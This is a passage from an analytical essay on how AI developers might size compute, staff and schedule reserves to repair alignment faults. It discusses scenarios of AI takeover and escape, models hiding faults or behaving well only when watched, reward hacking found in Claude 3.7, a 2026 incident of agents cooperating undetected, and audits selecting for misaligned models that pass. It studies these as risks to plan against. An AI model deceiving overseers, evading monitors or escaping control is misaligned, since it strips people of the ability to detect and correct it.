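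The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model flatter users, met all three conditions. OpenAI recognised the problem within days, still had the previous version, and needed little compute to restore it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies on the same option in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), which proposes that unsafe releases be "blocked or reversed". But withdrawing a model does not undo harm it has already done, and a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once other people have copies.

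A flaw from early in training takes much longer to fix. Suppose bad data introduces a flaw in week 6 of a 26-week training project, and testers notice it in week 22. If engineers can tell when the flaw arose, they can restart from a copy of the model saved in week 6, called a checkpoint, and lose 16 weeks. Otherwise they may have to start over and lose 22. Either loss exceeds the 12.1-week reserve calculated earlier for ten listed risks. Spare engineers would not help much without a large block of chips for the retraining. Finding the flaw a week earlier saves a week of repeated work, so better testing during training may be worth more than a larger reserve.

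In the worst case, an AI system gains enough power to stop anyone from correcting it or shutting it down. If nobody can reverse that, even fifty weeks of spare compute would not help.

The three cases differ mainly in timing. A repair succeeds only if:

time to notice + time to repair < time until the damage is permanent

Suppose monitors need 3 weeks to notice a fault, and engineers then need 10 weeks to repair it, or 4 if they have chips and staff in reserve. If the damage becomes permanent after 8 weeks, the reserve prevents this, because the repair is finished after 7 weeks instead of 13. If the damage becomes permanent after 2 weeks, no reserve is large enough, because a reserve shortens only the repair, and the time runs out before anyone notices the fault.

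Some losses of control would leave time for repair. Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, considers when AI systems would have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. A single system might have this advantage, or several might if they coordinated. Several systems might also disempower people by seeking power separately. If one agent escaped six months before another, people might regain control of the first before the second escaped. Engineers and chips held in reserve would be valuable in those six months, but much less so if the escapes came days apart.

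### Problems that first appear when failure is final

The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known argument that reserves miss the main danger. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes the time before AI can kill everyone from the time after. A commenter on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* wrote that people can learn from their failures in the first period, but that in the second "failure kills the observer". The difficulty remains even if progress between the two is gradual, because methods developed in the first period still have to work in the second.

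Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal, and his *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) sets out the reasoning. Any experiment that people are sure to survive uses a system too weak to defeat them. If that system reasons well, it will know that it is too weak and may behave well for that reason alone. Its good behaviour is therefore poor evidence of what a stronger system would do. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. If a problem appeared only once a system could defeat people, the developer would have no chance to spend its reserve on fixing it.

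The essay gives three historical examples of different ways a recovery plan can fail. One is the Viking 1 Mars lander, which NASA built to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, after the lander had spent six years on the planet, an update meant to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could then receive no further updates, which were the only means of repairing it. A developer that uses AI models to find and fix faults in other models runs a similar risk if the models doing the repairs share the fault.

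The Mars Observer probe went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit, and nobody had noticed the problem in time to act. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked and built up in its pipes over 11 months in space, which tests on Earth could not fully reproduce.

France, by contrast, had a reserve in 1940. Its commanders expected a German force to take at least three days, and probably a week, to cross the Ardennes forest, which would give French troops time to move into position. The Germans crossed too quickly for that plan to work. A commenter on *Irretrievability* describes all three cases as systems that went off course faster than anyone could correct them.

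These examples show that such failures happen, but not how often, since Yudkowsky chose them because they failed. Complex projects sometimes work the first time. Carlsmith cites the moon landing and attributes such successes to practice in lower-stakes conditions similar enough to the real ones. The disagreement is over whether today's AI systems are similar enough to the dangerous ones for practice on them to work.

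### Learning from weaker failures

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he rejects the claim that people can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. Carlsmith adds that developers might catch AIs attempting to take over and learn from the attempt. The alignment researcher Sam Marks has suggested that models may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to find a remedy.

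In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, Marks argued that each new level of capability brings some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker models can substantially reduce that chance. If there are six more levels, each with an independent 5% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. If work on weaker models halves the risk at each level, the total falls to about 14%. A reserve that pays for repairs to weaker models could therefore reduce the risk of a catastrophe that it could not repair.

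The dispute is over whether people can learn enough from weaker systems. Yudkowsky does not deny that they can learn something, but NASA learned from earlier probes and still lost the Mars Observer. Several commenters pointed out that historical analogies cannot settle whether people will learn enough. According to Lawfare's review of the book, the case for extinction depends on three open questions, one of which is what will happen before the first superhuman system.

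The July 2026 break-in gives some support to each side. It was a weaker form of loss of control, OpenAI could still stop the work, and it led to better monitoring. But a more capable group of agents might have used the months of unnoticed cooperation to make itself much harder to stop.

Developers could collect better evidence by keeping old checkpoints. When a serious fault surfaced in a new model, they could run the same test on its predecessors. If nearly every such fault had a weaker form in an older model, and repairs designed for the weaker form still worked on the stronger one, that would strengthen the case for learning by iteration. Yudkowsky and Soares's view would gain support if faults appeared without any earlier trace, if repairs stopped working as models improved, or if models behaved well only when they could tell that someone was watching. Researchers would need to define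 in advance what counts as a weaker form, because it is easy to find a vague resemblance afterwards.

Even if all of the last 20 serious faults had shown an early form, the data would still be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with about one in seven serious faults lacking one. That calculation also assumes that the next fault will resemble the earlier ones, which Yudkowsky disputes. A developer therefore has good reason to hold a reserve for faults that show an early form, but shouldn't count it as protection against the others.

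### Keeping a distance from the danger

A developer has to avoid getting close to failures it can't repair. Safety policies for the most advanced models usually do this with a capability buffer. The developer sets a warning level below the capability level it considers dangerous, and strengthens its protections or stops when a model reaches it. The buffer has to be larger than the progress a model could make between two rounds of tests.

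Early policies scheduled tests by effective compute, meaning the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's first policy, from the same year, required them after every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed to test after every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned tests every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning.

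A buffer measured in compute lasts less calendar time as progress speeds up. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a fourfold increase takes about seven months. At a hundredfold a year, it takes less than four months, so engineers have about half as long to prepare.

Later policies rely more on judgement. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses an alert threshold meant to flag when a model might reach a critical level before the next tests. The company can adjust the threshold if progress makes the buffer too small. Anthropic's February 2026 policy, which also weakened some earlier commitments, relies on risk reports every three to six months. This flexibility makes sense when the pace of progress changes, but outsiders can't check as easily whether a buffer still exists.

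The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explicitly requires a safety margin. The code is voluntary and gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to define in advance how much risk they will accept and to leave a margin when deciding whether a model meets that standard. The margin must allow for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and protections that someone might disable or get around.

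The code does not specify how large the margin should be, but it mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments, which a developer could measure. Suppose eight past assessments each underestimated a model's score on a 100-point test, by at most 12 points. By the rule given earlier for record delays, a warning level 12 points below the danger level would have an 8-in-9 chance of covering the next error. This method only works for abilities the developer already knows to test. The code lists four risks that every signatory must consider, including loss of control, and requires a search for others, but nobody can calculate a margin for a risk the search misses.

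### A margin needs a model of failure

A bridge's margin is the difference between the load it must carry, which engineers know, and the load at which it would fail, which they can calculate. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher and former physicist at an engineering firm, describes how engineers build up such knowledge. They model how a whole system's performance depends on its parts, including the chance and consequences of each part failing. They then use the model to work out how much margin, redundancy and inspection the system needs.

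In this kind of engineering, tests produce many measurements as well as a pass or fail. Engineers compare the measurements with the model's predictions, and a mismatch can reveal a problem that nobody had thought of. If a component survives a vibration test but bends twice as far as predicted, it has passed, but the engineers have learned that they don't understand it. Byrnes's former colleagues used these methods on a component of the Parker Solar Probe. They could not test it in the Sun's outer atmosphere beforehand, but it worked there the first time.

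No comparable model connects a language model's training to how it will behave in a situation unlike its tests. A fourfold buffer in effective compute separates two amounts of computation, but nobody knows how far either amount is from a loss of control, or whether the danger increases gradually between them. Byrnes compares relying on gradual progress to testing a bomb at a tenth of its full yield, then at two-tenths, to see whether the full explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Without a theory of ignition that connects one yield to the next, each safe test shows only that its own yield was safe.

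The 1986 Chernobyl disaster shows what can happen when operators are given a safety margin without understanding the reason for it. The reactor's rules set a minimum operating reactivity margin, which is roughly the amount of neutron-absorbing material in the core, measured in control rods. When the margin was too low, an emergency shutdown could briefly increase the reactor's power. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group's 1992 review found that operators could not easily see the current value and did not understand why a low value was so dangerous.

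One commenter argued in reply to Byrnes that engineering methods could still make AI highly reliable at narrow tasks, much as vehicle engineering makes cars safer without solving every problem that traffic causes. Byrnes answered that a car tested only on a dry indoor track may fail in cold rain. Both points seem right, and they suggest that a capability buffer is most useful when someone can describe the failure. Security engineers can explain how a model with a given cyber ability might break out of a cluster, so OpenAI had good reason to act on early signs of Astra's abilities. If nobody has described the failure, the same buffer gives the developer more time to look for it but doesn't provide a known degree of safety.

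### Waiting before a model helps build the next

A waiting period provides that extra time by delaying the use of a new model to build its successors. When each generation of AI improves the next, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Amodei (2026) proposed that US law require such a wait in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He suggested "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" for models with significantly greater capabilities, and would let a government agency extend the wait substantially (quoted in Lifland, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026).

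The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) that Anthropic will wait only 14 days, as an experiment, though Amodei said it might lengthen the period. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls this hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, for the sake of argument, six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

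In August, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, had suggested a much longer wait. Its *How to pace the US frontier* would allow AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The group argues that this would postpone the point at which models could sabotage research or align their successors to themselves. The public would also be able to use each model before it could work on the next one, which would give society more time to respond. The wait would slow progress most if self-improvement turned out to be fast, which is when the risk would be greatest.

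Shorter waits would slow progress less than their length might suggest. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the one waiting. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

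Besides slowing progress, a wait gives hidden problems time to surface before the model influences its successor, much as insurers learn of more claims the longer they wait. The discovery pattern from the insurance example gives a rough idea of how much a wait would reveal. If problems surfaced at a steady rate within the first quarter, and the model was released to customers at the start of the wait, the periods would compare as follows.

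| Waiting period | Share of problems found before the model helps build another |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 7% |
| 60 days | 30% |
| 90 days | 45% |
| 9 months | 91% |

The percentages come from invented counts, but the pattern would hold wherever problems take months to surface. Finding a fault during the wait also keeps the repair smaller, because once a model has produced training data for its successor, engineers have to check both models, even if the data looks as harmless as the number lists in the owl experiment.

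A recent delay at Anthropic illustrates the difference between the two purposes. The company postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no incident forced it to. Lifland estimates that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. Yet Amodei said the delay had helped Anthropic move staff into security and monitoring and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These were not alignment faults, and many may have been minor. The extra staff probably mattered as much as the extra time.

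Some problems would go undetected through any of these waits. Asbestos claims took decades to arrive, and a model that deliberately hid a fault could keep hiding it for nine months. A fault that appears only when a model does AI research might not surface while the rule bars the model from that work. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring. Developers could then watch a new model do similar work without using the results to build its successor, but the AI Futures Project warns that such exemptions could make the rule complicated or easy to evade.

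A longer wait also has greater downsides. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China in AI capabilities by about four to eight months, and Amodei opposes a general pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. An individual developer loses the waiting time whether or not anything goes wrong. If testers find a serious fault on day 50 of a 60-day wait, the remaining ten days probably won't be enough to repair it, so the developer will also need a reserve.

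## Sizing the compute, staff and schedule reserves

Because compute, staff and calendar time can rarely stand in for one another, a developer has to size a separate reserve of each.

### Why spare chips cannot replace spare engineers

In 1975 Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later. New people need time to learn the work, and the people already doing it have to teach them. Coordination also gets harder, because a team of 6 contains 15 pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, and a team of 12 contains 66. Brooks called his rule an "outrageous oversimplification", and extra people do help if they join early, already know the code or take on a task that is easy to hand over. A staff reserve should therefore consist of people who know the training systems before anything goes wrong.

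Extra chips speed up only the computing part of a repair. Suppose a repair takes three rounds, each with a week-long experiment followed by a week in which engineers work out what to try next. The repair takes six weeks. Doubling the chips might halve the length of each experiment and bring the total down to four and a half weeks, but even unlimited chips could not bring it below three. Extra chips save more time when the engineers already have several possible repairs to test at once, and they don't help when nobody knows what to run.

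AI agents loosen this limit, since a developer can use chips to run agents that write code and analyse results. But an alignment fault may affect the models that would do this work. In Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, the alignment researcher Sam Bowman warns that a developer with misaligned models would, at best, face "enormous opportunity costs" because it could not trust its best tools. It could use an older model instead, but would get less done. It seems unwise to count agents towards the staff reserve unless they run on a model that the fault cannot have affected.

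### A budget for one year

Suppose a developer expects 25 ordinary problems and 3 major ones over the next year. An ordinary problem takes 4 staff-weeks to repair. A major one takes 60 staff-weeks, 3% of the year's research compute and a two-week halt in training. The average need is:

- Staff: 25 × 4 + 3 × 60 = 280 staff-weeks
- Compute: 3 × 3% = 9% of the year's research compute
- Calendar time: 3 × 2 = 6 weeks

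As with listed risks, a reserve equal to the average would often be too small. If major problems arrive independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is *λ*, the chance of exactly *k* problems is:

*λ*^*k* × e^(−*λ*) / *k*!

Adding up these chances gives the confidence level for each size of reserve. The staff figures include 100 staff-weeks for ordinary problems.

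| Major problems covered | Staff-weeks | Compute | Halts | Confidence if 3 are expected | Confidence if 1, 3 or 5 are expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 280 | 9% | 6 weeks | 65% | 63% |
| 4 | 340 | 12% | 8 weeks | 82% | 75% |
| 5 | 400 | 15% | 10 weeks | 92% | 84% |
| 6 | 460 | 18% | 12 weeks | 97% | 91% |
| 7 | 520 | 21% | 14 weeks | 99% | 95% |

The last column is for a developer that doesn't know the rate and thinks expected counts of 1, 3 and 5 are equally likely. The average is still 3, but 95% confidence now requires covering 7 major problems, which takes 21% of the year's research compute and 14 weeks. Most developers are probably in this position, because major problems are too rare for a development triangle to forecast and the figure of 3 is mostly judgement.

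Ordinary problems have little effect on how much the developer needs beyond the average. The developer would face more than 33 of them in about one year in twenty. Repairing 33 takes 32 staff-weeks more than repairing the average of 25, which is about half the time needed for one extra major problem.

Because each major problem uses all three resources, the reserve that covers the fewest problems determines the confidence level. A developer with compute for six major problems but engineers for only three has 65% confidence, not 97%, and may never be able to use half of its compute reserve.

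The calculation also assumes that every major problem needs the same resources, although one that took 180 staff-weeks would use as much staff time as three of the assumed size. It also assumes that problems arise independently, and shared causes would make years with many problems more common. When problems coincide, two repairs can share one halt, which saves some calendar time, but each repair still needs its own staff time and compute.

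### Engineers who are not fully booked

A team of 5.4 engineers would supply the yearly total of 280 staff-weeks, but it would have no time to spare. Because the work arrives unevenly, its backlog would keep growing.

A standard formula from queueing theory shows how much slack matters. Suppose one team receives problems at random times and deals with them in order. If *ρ* is the share of its time that the team is busy, the average wait before work starts on a new problem is:

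*ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) × average job length

When a team is busy 80% of the time, each new problem waits 4 times as long as an average job takes. At 95%, it waits 19 times as long.

This version assumes that job lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which long jobs are less common than short ones but not extremely rare. Job lengths in the hypothetical budget vary more, with 25 jobs of 4 staff-weeks and 3 of 60, for an average of 10. The general version of the formula doubles the wait because a new problem is quite likely to arrive while the team is working on one of the 60-staff-week jobs.

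| Engineers | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 90% | 29 weeks |
| 7 | 77% | 9.5 weeks |
| 8 | 67% | 5.1 weeks |
| 10 | 54% | 2.3 weeks |
| 12 | 45% | 1.4 weeks |

Going from six engineers to eight cuts the average wait by 24 weeks, but going from ten to twelve cuts it by only one. These are long-run averages, and a six-person team that started the year with no backlog would take a long time to build a 29-week queue. The table also assumes the whole team works on one problem at a time and can divide the work perfectly, which Brooks would dispute.

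In practice, a team would drop ordinary work for a major problem. If an eight-person team always did this, major problems would wait an average of 2.9 weeks, all of it while the team finished repairing earlier major ones. Ordinary problems would take longer to clear.

A ten-person team would spend almost half its time without a fault to repair, which is hard to justify if the engineers sit idle. *My slack budget*, an essay on personal time management, recommends keeping enough slack to absorb three surprise problems a week, and one commenter suggests filling it with projects that are easy to put aside when something more important comes up. The engineers could likewise widen test coverage or document the training systems, which would also keep their knowledge fresh. This work has to be easy to drop, because an engineer whose absence would delay a launch is not available for repairs, even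 if the staffing plan counts them as part of the reserve.

### One buffer for the whole schedule

A planner can add spare time to every stage of a project or hold it in one block at the end. The management writer Eliyahu Goldratt argued for a single block in the late 1990s, in a method called critical chain scheduling. The critical chain is the sequence of tasks that determines how long the project takes. It includes tasks that wait for the same people or machines and tasks that depend on earlier results.

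*On the merits and pitfalls of critical chain scheduling* (Herroelen and Leus, 2000) explains the reasoning for pooling schedule reserves. Planners commonly give each task enough time for an 80 to 90% chance of finishing on schedule. People then start late or let the work expand to fill the time, so delays carry over to the next task but early finishes do not. Goldratt proposed giving each task only enough time for an even chance of finishing and moving the spare time into a shared project buffer. This buffer is usually half as long as the critical chain.

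Suppose a training project has nine tasks in sequence, each with an even chance of finishing in 4 weeks and a safe estimate of 7. Padding every task gives a schedule of 63 weeks. Under Goldratt's rule the tasks take 36 weeks and the buffer 18, for a total of 54. A more detailed method squares each task's 3 weeks of padding, adds up the squares and takes the square root:

√(9 × 3²) = 9 weeks

The schedule is then 45 weeks. This buffer can be smaller because some tasks will finish early while others run late.

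Herroelen and Leus object that the half-length rule makes the buffer grow in proportion to the chain, so a two-year project could end up with a one-year buffer. They also note that the square-root method assumes independent tasks. At the correlation of 0.3 used earlier for listed risks, the nine tasks would need a buffer of 16.6 weeks, close to the 18 weeks under the half-length rule. That rule may therefore be less wasteful for AI training than for projects whose delays have unrelated causes.

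Both methods size the buffer from the planned tasks, so neither allows for halts caused by unidentified problems. A developer that expected a 9-week buffer to absorb four two-week halts would have one week left for all other delays. The 8 to 14 weeks in the hypothetical budget must therefore be added to this buffer. The developer should still hold them as one block, since it cannot know which stage a fault will interrupt.

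Critical chain scheduling also uses capacity buffers, which are periods of idle time on the resource that most limits the organisation. For OpenAI in August 2026, that resource seems to have been the engineers who could check and rebuild workloads. But Herroelen and Leus warn that the critical chain can change during a project. If a halt stops one sequence of tasks for two weeks, another may determine the finishing date, and a planner who keeps protecting the original chain will no longer be protecting that date.

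### How much of a lead alignment could use

If a developer is unwilling to be overtaken, its lead over its closest rival limits how much calendar time it can hold in reserve. Several alignment researchers have estimated how long that lead would have to be, and most of their estimates are far longer than a few two-week halts.

The longest-standing estimate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. According to Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, an aligned project would take at least 50% longer than one that cut every corner, or two years longer, whichever is less. A one-year project would become at least 18 months, and a six-year project at least eight years. The comparison assumes that both projects have the same ideas and computing resources, and that the aligned project moves quickly where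 it can while keeping its chance of success above 25%.

The 50% figure rests on analogies. Surgeons take longer to operate on people than they would to operate on large plants if killing 10% of the plants were acceptable. NASA has produced nearly bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line. These comparisons make a large delay plausible, but nobody measured the 50%. The figure also includes planned work, such as building monitoring tools and reviewing each design change, so it is not an estimate of the reserve. For a one-year project, it implies at least 26 extra weeks. The 14 weeks in the most cautious row of the budget would take up about half of that time.

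Arbital also argues that a team that does not fully understand its system has to spend more on strengthening every part, because it cannot tell in advance which part will come close to failing. For faults that the team can repair in time, holding a reserve takes fewer resources than strengthening everything, because the team can spend it on whichever part turns out to be weak.

In July 2017, Nate Soares listed possible causes of such delays in *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*. He imagines a company that could have its system improving itself within a year if it ignored the consequences, and gives 17 kinds of discovery that might force the company to redesign or retrain large parts of the system. In one, the engineers want an alarm for certain kinds of thought but cannot read the system's internal language. In another, outsiders can easily trick or blackmail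 the system, and hardening it takes many months. Several other repairs would also take months, so two in succession could exceed the 14-week reserve.

Soares gives no probabilities and calls the list narrow. It also predates today's language models, and some entries fit a system of many hand-connected modules better than a single large network. Soares warned that live monitoring might slow a system intolerably, and a mild form of this problem has since appeared. OpenAI's new monitors add about 20% to the inference compute they cover, which the company evidently finds tolerable. Soares worries more that a team might see clear signs that its model intended to kill people and have no idea how to change it. Extra weeks would help only if someone used them to find a way. The list's preface says that a careful developer would need a lead of more than a year.

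In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) suggests that strong international cooperation might provide a lead of 10 years for safety work, action by the US government 1 to 3 years, and a leading company's own advantage 2 to 9 months. Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under the 10-year plan and 75% in a fifth case with almost no dedicated effort. These estimates are personal judgements. The plans with longer leads also assume more political support, so the difference in risk is not due to time alone.

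A two-month lead is long enough for four of the budget's two-week halts. *What's the short timeline plan?* considers a company that will accept a delay of up to three months, which is long enough for six. If the developer is unsure how many major problems to expect, four halts give 75% confidence and six give 91%. Both figures are below 95%, even assuming that the company spends its whole lead on repairs.

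A company that leads by several months may want to save some of that time. For such a company, *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* favours accepting some risk of losing control at earlier stages in order to have more time to make the handoff safe. The handoff is the point at which people leave AI systems to carry on the work. On this view, each halt for an early fault uses up time that the company may need more later. This is a reason to keep early halts short, but only a weak reason to skip them, because a fault left in an early model can spread to the models it helps to build.

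### Time for repeated attempts

The budget allows one two-week halt for each major problem, but the first repair may not work. Bowman's bumpers plan, named after the barriers that keep bowling balls out of the gutters, assumes that repairs may take several attempts. Developers fine-tune a model and audit it with several largely independent methods, such as examining its internal activity, trying to provoke bad behaviour and monitoring it after release. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, they look for the likely cause, return to an earlier stage of fine-tuning, change something and train again. They repeat this until the signs stop. If the same failure keeps coming back, they change the plan.

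Anthropic has already done this on a small scale. It tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, found reward hacking on coding tasks, and partly fixed it by changing the fine-tuning. Bowman expects the process to succeed after a fairly small number of rounds, but acknowledges that each round might mean throwing away much of an expensive training run. In that case, the plan would work only if competitors and regulators left the developer enough time to complete the rounds.

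Suppose each attempt takes three weeks and has a 50% chance of producing a model with no warning signs. The developer needs two attempts on average, but has to allow for five to be at least 95% sure of success, because 1 − 0.5⁵ is about 97%. The first attempt is already in the schedule, so the other four need 12 weeks of reserve. If each attempt has only a 30% chance, the developer has to allow for nine, and the reserve rises to 24 weeks. That is far more than the two-week halt in the budget, and it covers only one fault.

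Extra time also helps only up to a point, because repeating the same tests, Bowman warns, selects for models that can pass them, whether or not they are aligned. If a developer has only two or three ways of detecting misalignment and is unlucky, a few rounds of testing could be enough to let a dangerous model through. A developer with many strong and varied methods might be able to run thousands of rounds.

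After a long run of failed attempts, a model that finally passes its audits is more likely to be misaligned. Suppose the audits always pass an aligned model and miss 5% of misaligned ones. If half of all attempts produce an aligned model, about 5% of the models that pass are misaligned. If only one attempt in ten does, the share rises to 31%, because there are more misaligned models for the audits to miss and fewer aligned ones to pass. A developer that expected to succeed in two rounds and reaches the ninth should suspect that it is in the second situation. How large a retraining reserve is useful therefore depends on the quality of the audits, and after some number of rounds the remaining time is better spent on a different method.

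### Idle chips and chips on loan

Compute can't be saved up, because a chip that sits idle in March does no extra work in October. A developer that reserves 12% of the year's research compute, enough for four major problems at 3% each, could set aside 12% of its research chips all year. Those chips would need 13 weeks to supply the compute for one repair, so a fault found in November would occupy them until February. If the developer could instead reassign half of its research chips when a fault is found, the same work would take about three weeks.

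A developer can lend its reserved chips to researchers on the condition that it can recall them at any time. The reserve is then a right to use many chips for a short period. Lending also avoids most of the waste of keeping chips idle. If a developer reserved enough compute for seven major problems because it was unsure how often they occur, and kept the chips idle until needed, it would on average use 8.7% of the year's research compute on repairs and leave 12.3% unused.

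Some borrowers of reserved compute can tolerate interruptions much better than others. AI companies try to keep their services for customers running more than 99.9% of the time, according to Greenblatt's *One “9” of uptime reliability for dangerously powerful AIs might suffice*. Research is less sensitive to downtime. Greenblatt estimates that if AIs doing research took one random day off each week, productivity would fall by not much more than a seventh, and that 10% downtime would reduce it by about 10%. The argument is about stopping powerful AIs to investigate alarms, but it applies equally to recalling their chips. Greenblatt also recommends shutdown drills, which would reveal any job that could not stop safely. Drills for a reserve would also show whether any borrower had come to depend on the borrowed chips.

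If chips are recalled during a training job, the job loses its progress since the last checkpoint, and researchers may avoid long experiments on chips that could be recalled. The chips also have to suit the work needed to fix the alignment problem. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes a stock-market filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" shared by research, customers and internal use. Anthropic also warns in the filing that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits them poorly.

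Halting all the research chips for two weeks would free 3.8% of the year's research compute, more than the 3% that a repair needs in the hypothetical budget. If the developer could run the repair on those chips, it would hardly need a separate compute reserve. It cannot count on this when the fault involves the cluster itself, as OpenAI found in 2026 when safety work had to move to new environments. The best arrangement is probably a small, separate idle cluster where engineers can start diagnosing a fault the same day, with a right to recall many more chips once they know what to run.

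### Taking compute from customers or from research

A developer can hold spare chips by lending them out, but someone has to give them up when the developer recalls them. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a related choice, in which a company that wants more compute for safety research can take it from customers or from capability research, the work of making models more powerful.

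The model starts with 50% of compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. It covers an 18-month period that begins when AI can automate coding and ends when AI outperforms the top human experts. Total compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe over the period is 75%. Gan takes this figure from the AI Futures Project's worked example and does not treat it as an estimate. A regulator limits the service customers lose to about 2.1 months' worth in the main case, and limits the delay to any advance in capability to 12 months.

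Safety research gains knowledge that reduces all later danger. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. When that share is *s*, the rate of learning relative to the starting point is:

½ + ½ × √(*s* / 5%)

In the main case, customers can give up enough compute to raise the safety share from 5% to 14.8%. This increases the rate of learning by only 36%, but lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. If the company does most of the extra safety work early, the chance falls to 51% for the same loss of service, because early knowledge reduces more of the remaining danger. If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, early safety work lowers it to 14%.

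Taking compute from capability research reduces the danger by 25% more per unit than taking it from customers, because slower progress leaves more time to learn. But it also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will release when it finishes. The better source therefore depends on how much of the compute customers can use afterwards. If they can use more than 63.5% of it, the company should take the extra compute from customers; if less, it should take some from capability research too.

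The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If capability research starts with more than 64% of compute, taking compute from it sacrifices less value than taking it from customers, however much customers can use later. The same is true if customers value additional service much less as they get more of it. Gan concludes from Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 that the extra compute should come from slowing capability research, although those accounts do not separate research from free users and internal use.

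The finding most relevant to unidentified faults comes from Gan, which considers a company that must fix its shares of resources before it knows how well safety research will work. Gan tests 13 scenarios, including ones where safety research is more or less productive or its results carry over poorly to stronger models. In the ten where safety work does not also speed up capabilities, the best fixed shares leave the chance of catastrophe within 0.28 percentage points of what the company could achieve with full knowledge. The gap is small because the lost service and the delay are the same however well the research works, so the company knows from the start which choices are within its limits.

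When safety work also speeds up capabilities, committing early can lose about 5 to 8 percentage points. In these cases, Gan assumes that each unit of safety compute advances capabilities as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research. Progress then slows less than expected and customers lose less, so a company that had known this could have done more safety research. All the comparisons are between shares that stay constant.

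This is some support for setting a compute share in advance, even when nobody knows exactly what it will be used for. But Gan's model has no sudden faults, halts or repairs. Its safety research starts immediately and helps most early on, whereas a reserve has to be available from the first month to the last. A developer therefore needs both planned safety research and a reserve. If research uses half of all compute, as at the start of Gan's model, the hypothetical budget's reserve of 12% to 21% of research compute is 6% to 10.5% of the total, on top of the 14.8% for planned safety research.

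## Why reserves are spent before they are needed

A developer that sets aside eight weeks in January may find in June that none are left. That alone does not show that anyone misused the reserve.

### Four ways to end up with nothing

Suppose the eight-week reserve was meant to cover four major faults, each requiring a two-week halt. If four faults had appeared by June, the developer used the reserve properly. If six had appeared, it was probably too small. If a manager gave two weeks to a late data supplier and six to extra features, that was a raid. Returning the weeks in June because the spring had been quiet would also be a raid, but returning them after the period of risk had ended would be an ordinary release.

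Releasing a reserve early can leave too little for problems that surface later, even if it looks thrifty. In the insurance example, 55% of a model's problems had yet to surface after the first quarter. A manager who gave back 75% of the reserve at that point would have 25% left to handle them.

To tell the cases apart, a developer needs the original calculation behind the reserve and a log showing each withdrawal's date, amount, the fault it covered and the number of faults still expected. Someone who isn't spending the reserve should check the stated purpose of each withdrawal, because almost any delay can be described as a fault.

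One year of records is not enough to tell whether a reserve was too low or the developer was unlucky. A developer that expects three major faults a year and reserves enough for four will run short in about 18% of years even if its estimate is correct. It would run short two years in a row only about 3% of the time, so two consecutive shortfalls would be a good reason to revisit the estimate.

Some spending is hard to classify even with a good log. CMAA, the construction managers' association, warns project owners about contingency turning into "a second budget for decisions nobody made in time". An AI developer would be using its reserve this way if it put off choosing its training data and then charged the three-week delay to the fault reserve. The delay would be real and nobody would have been dishonest, but the reserve would have covered a late decision instead of an unidentified problem.

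### Money that never comes back

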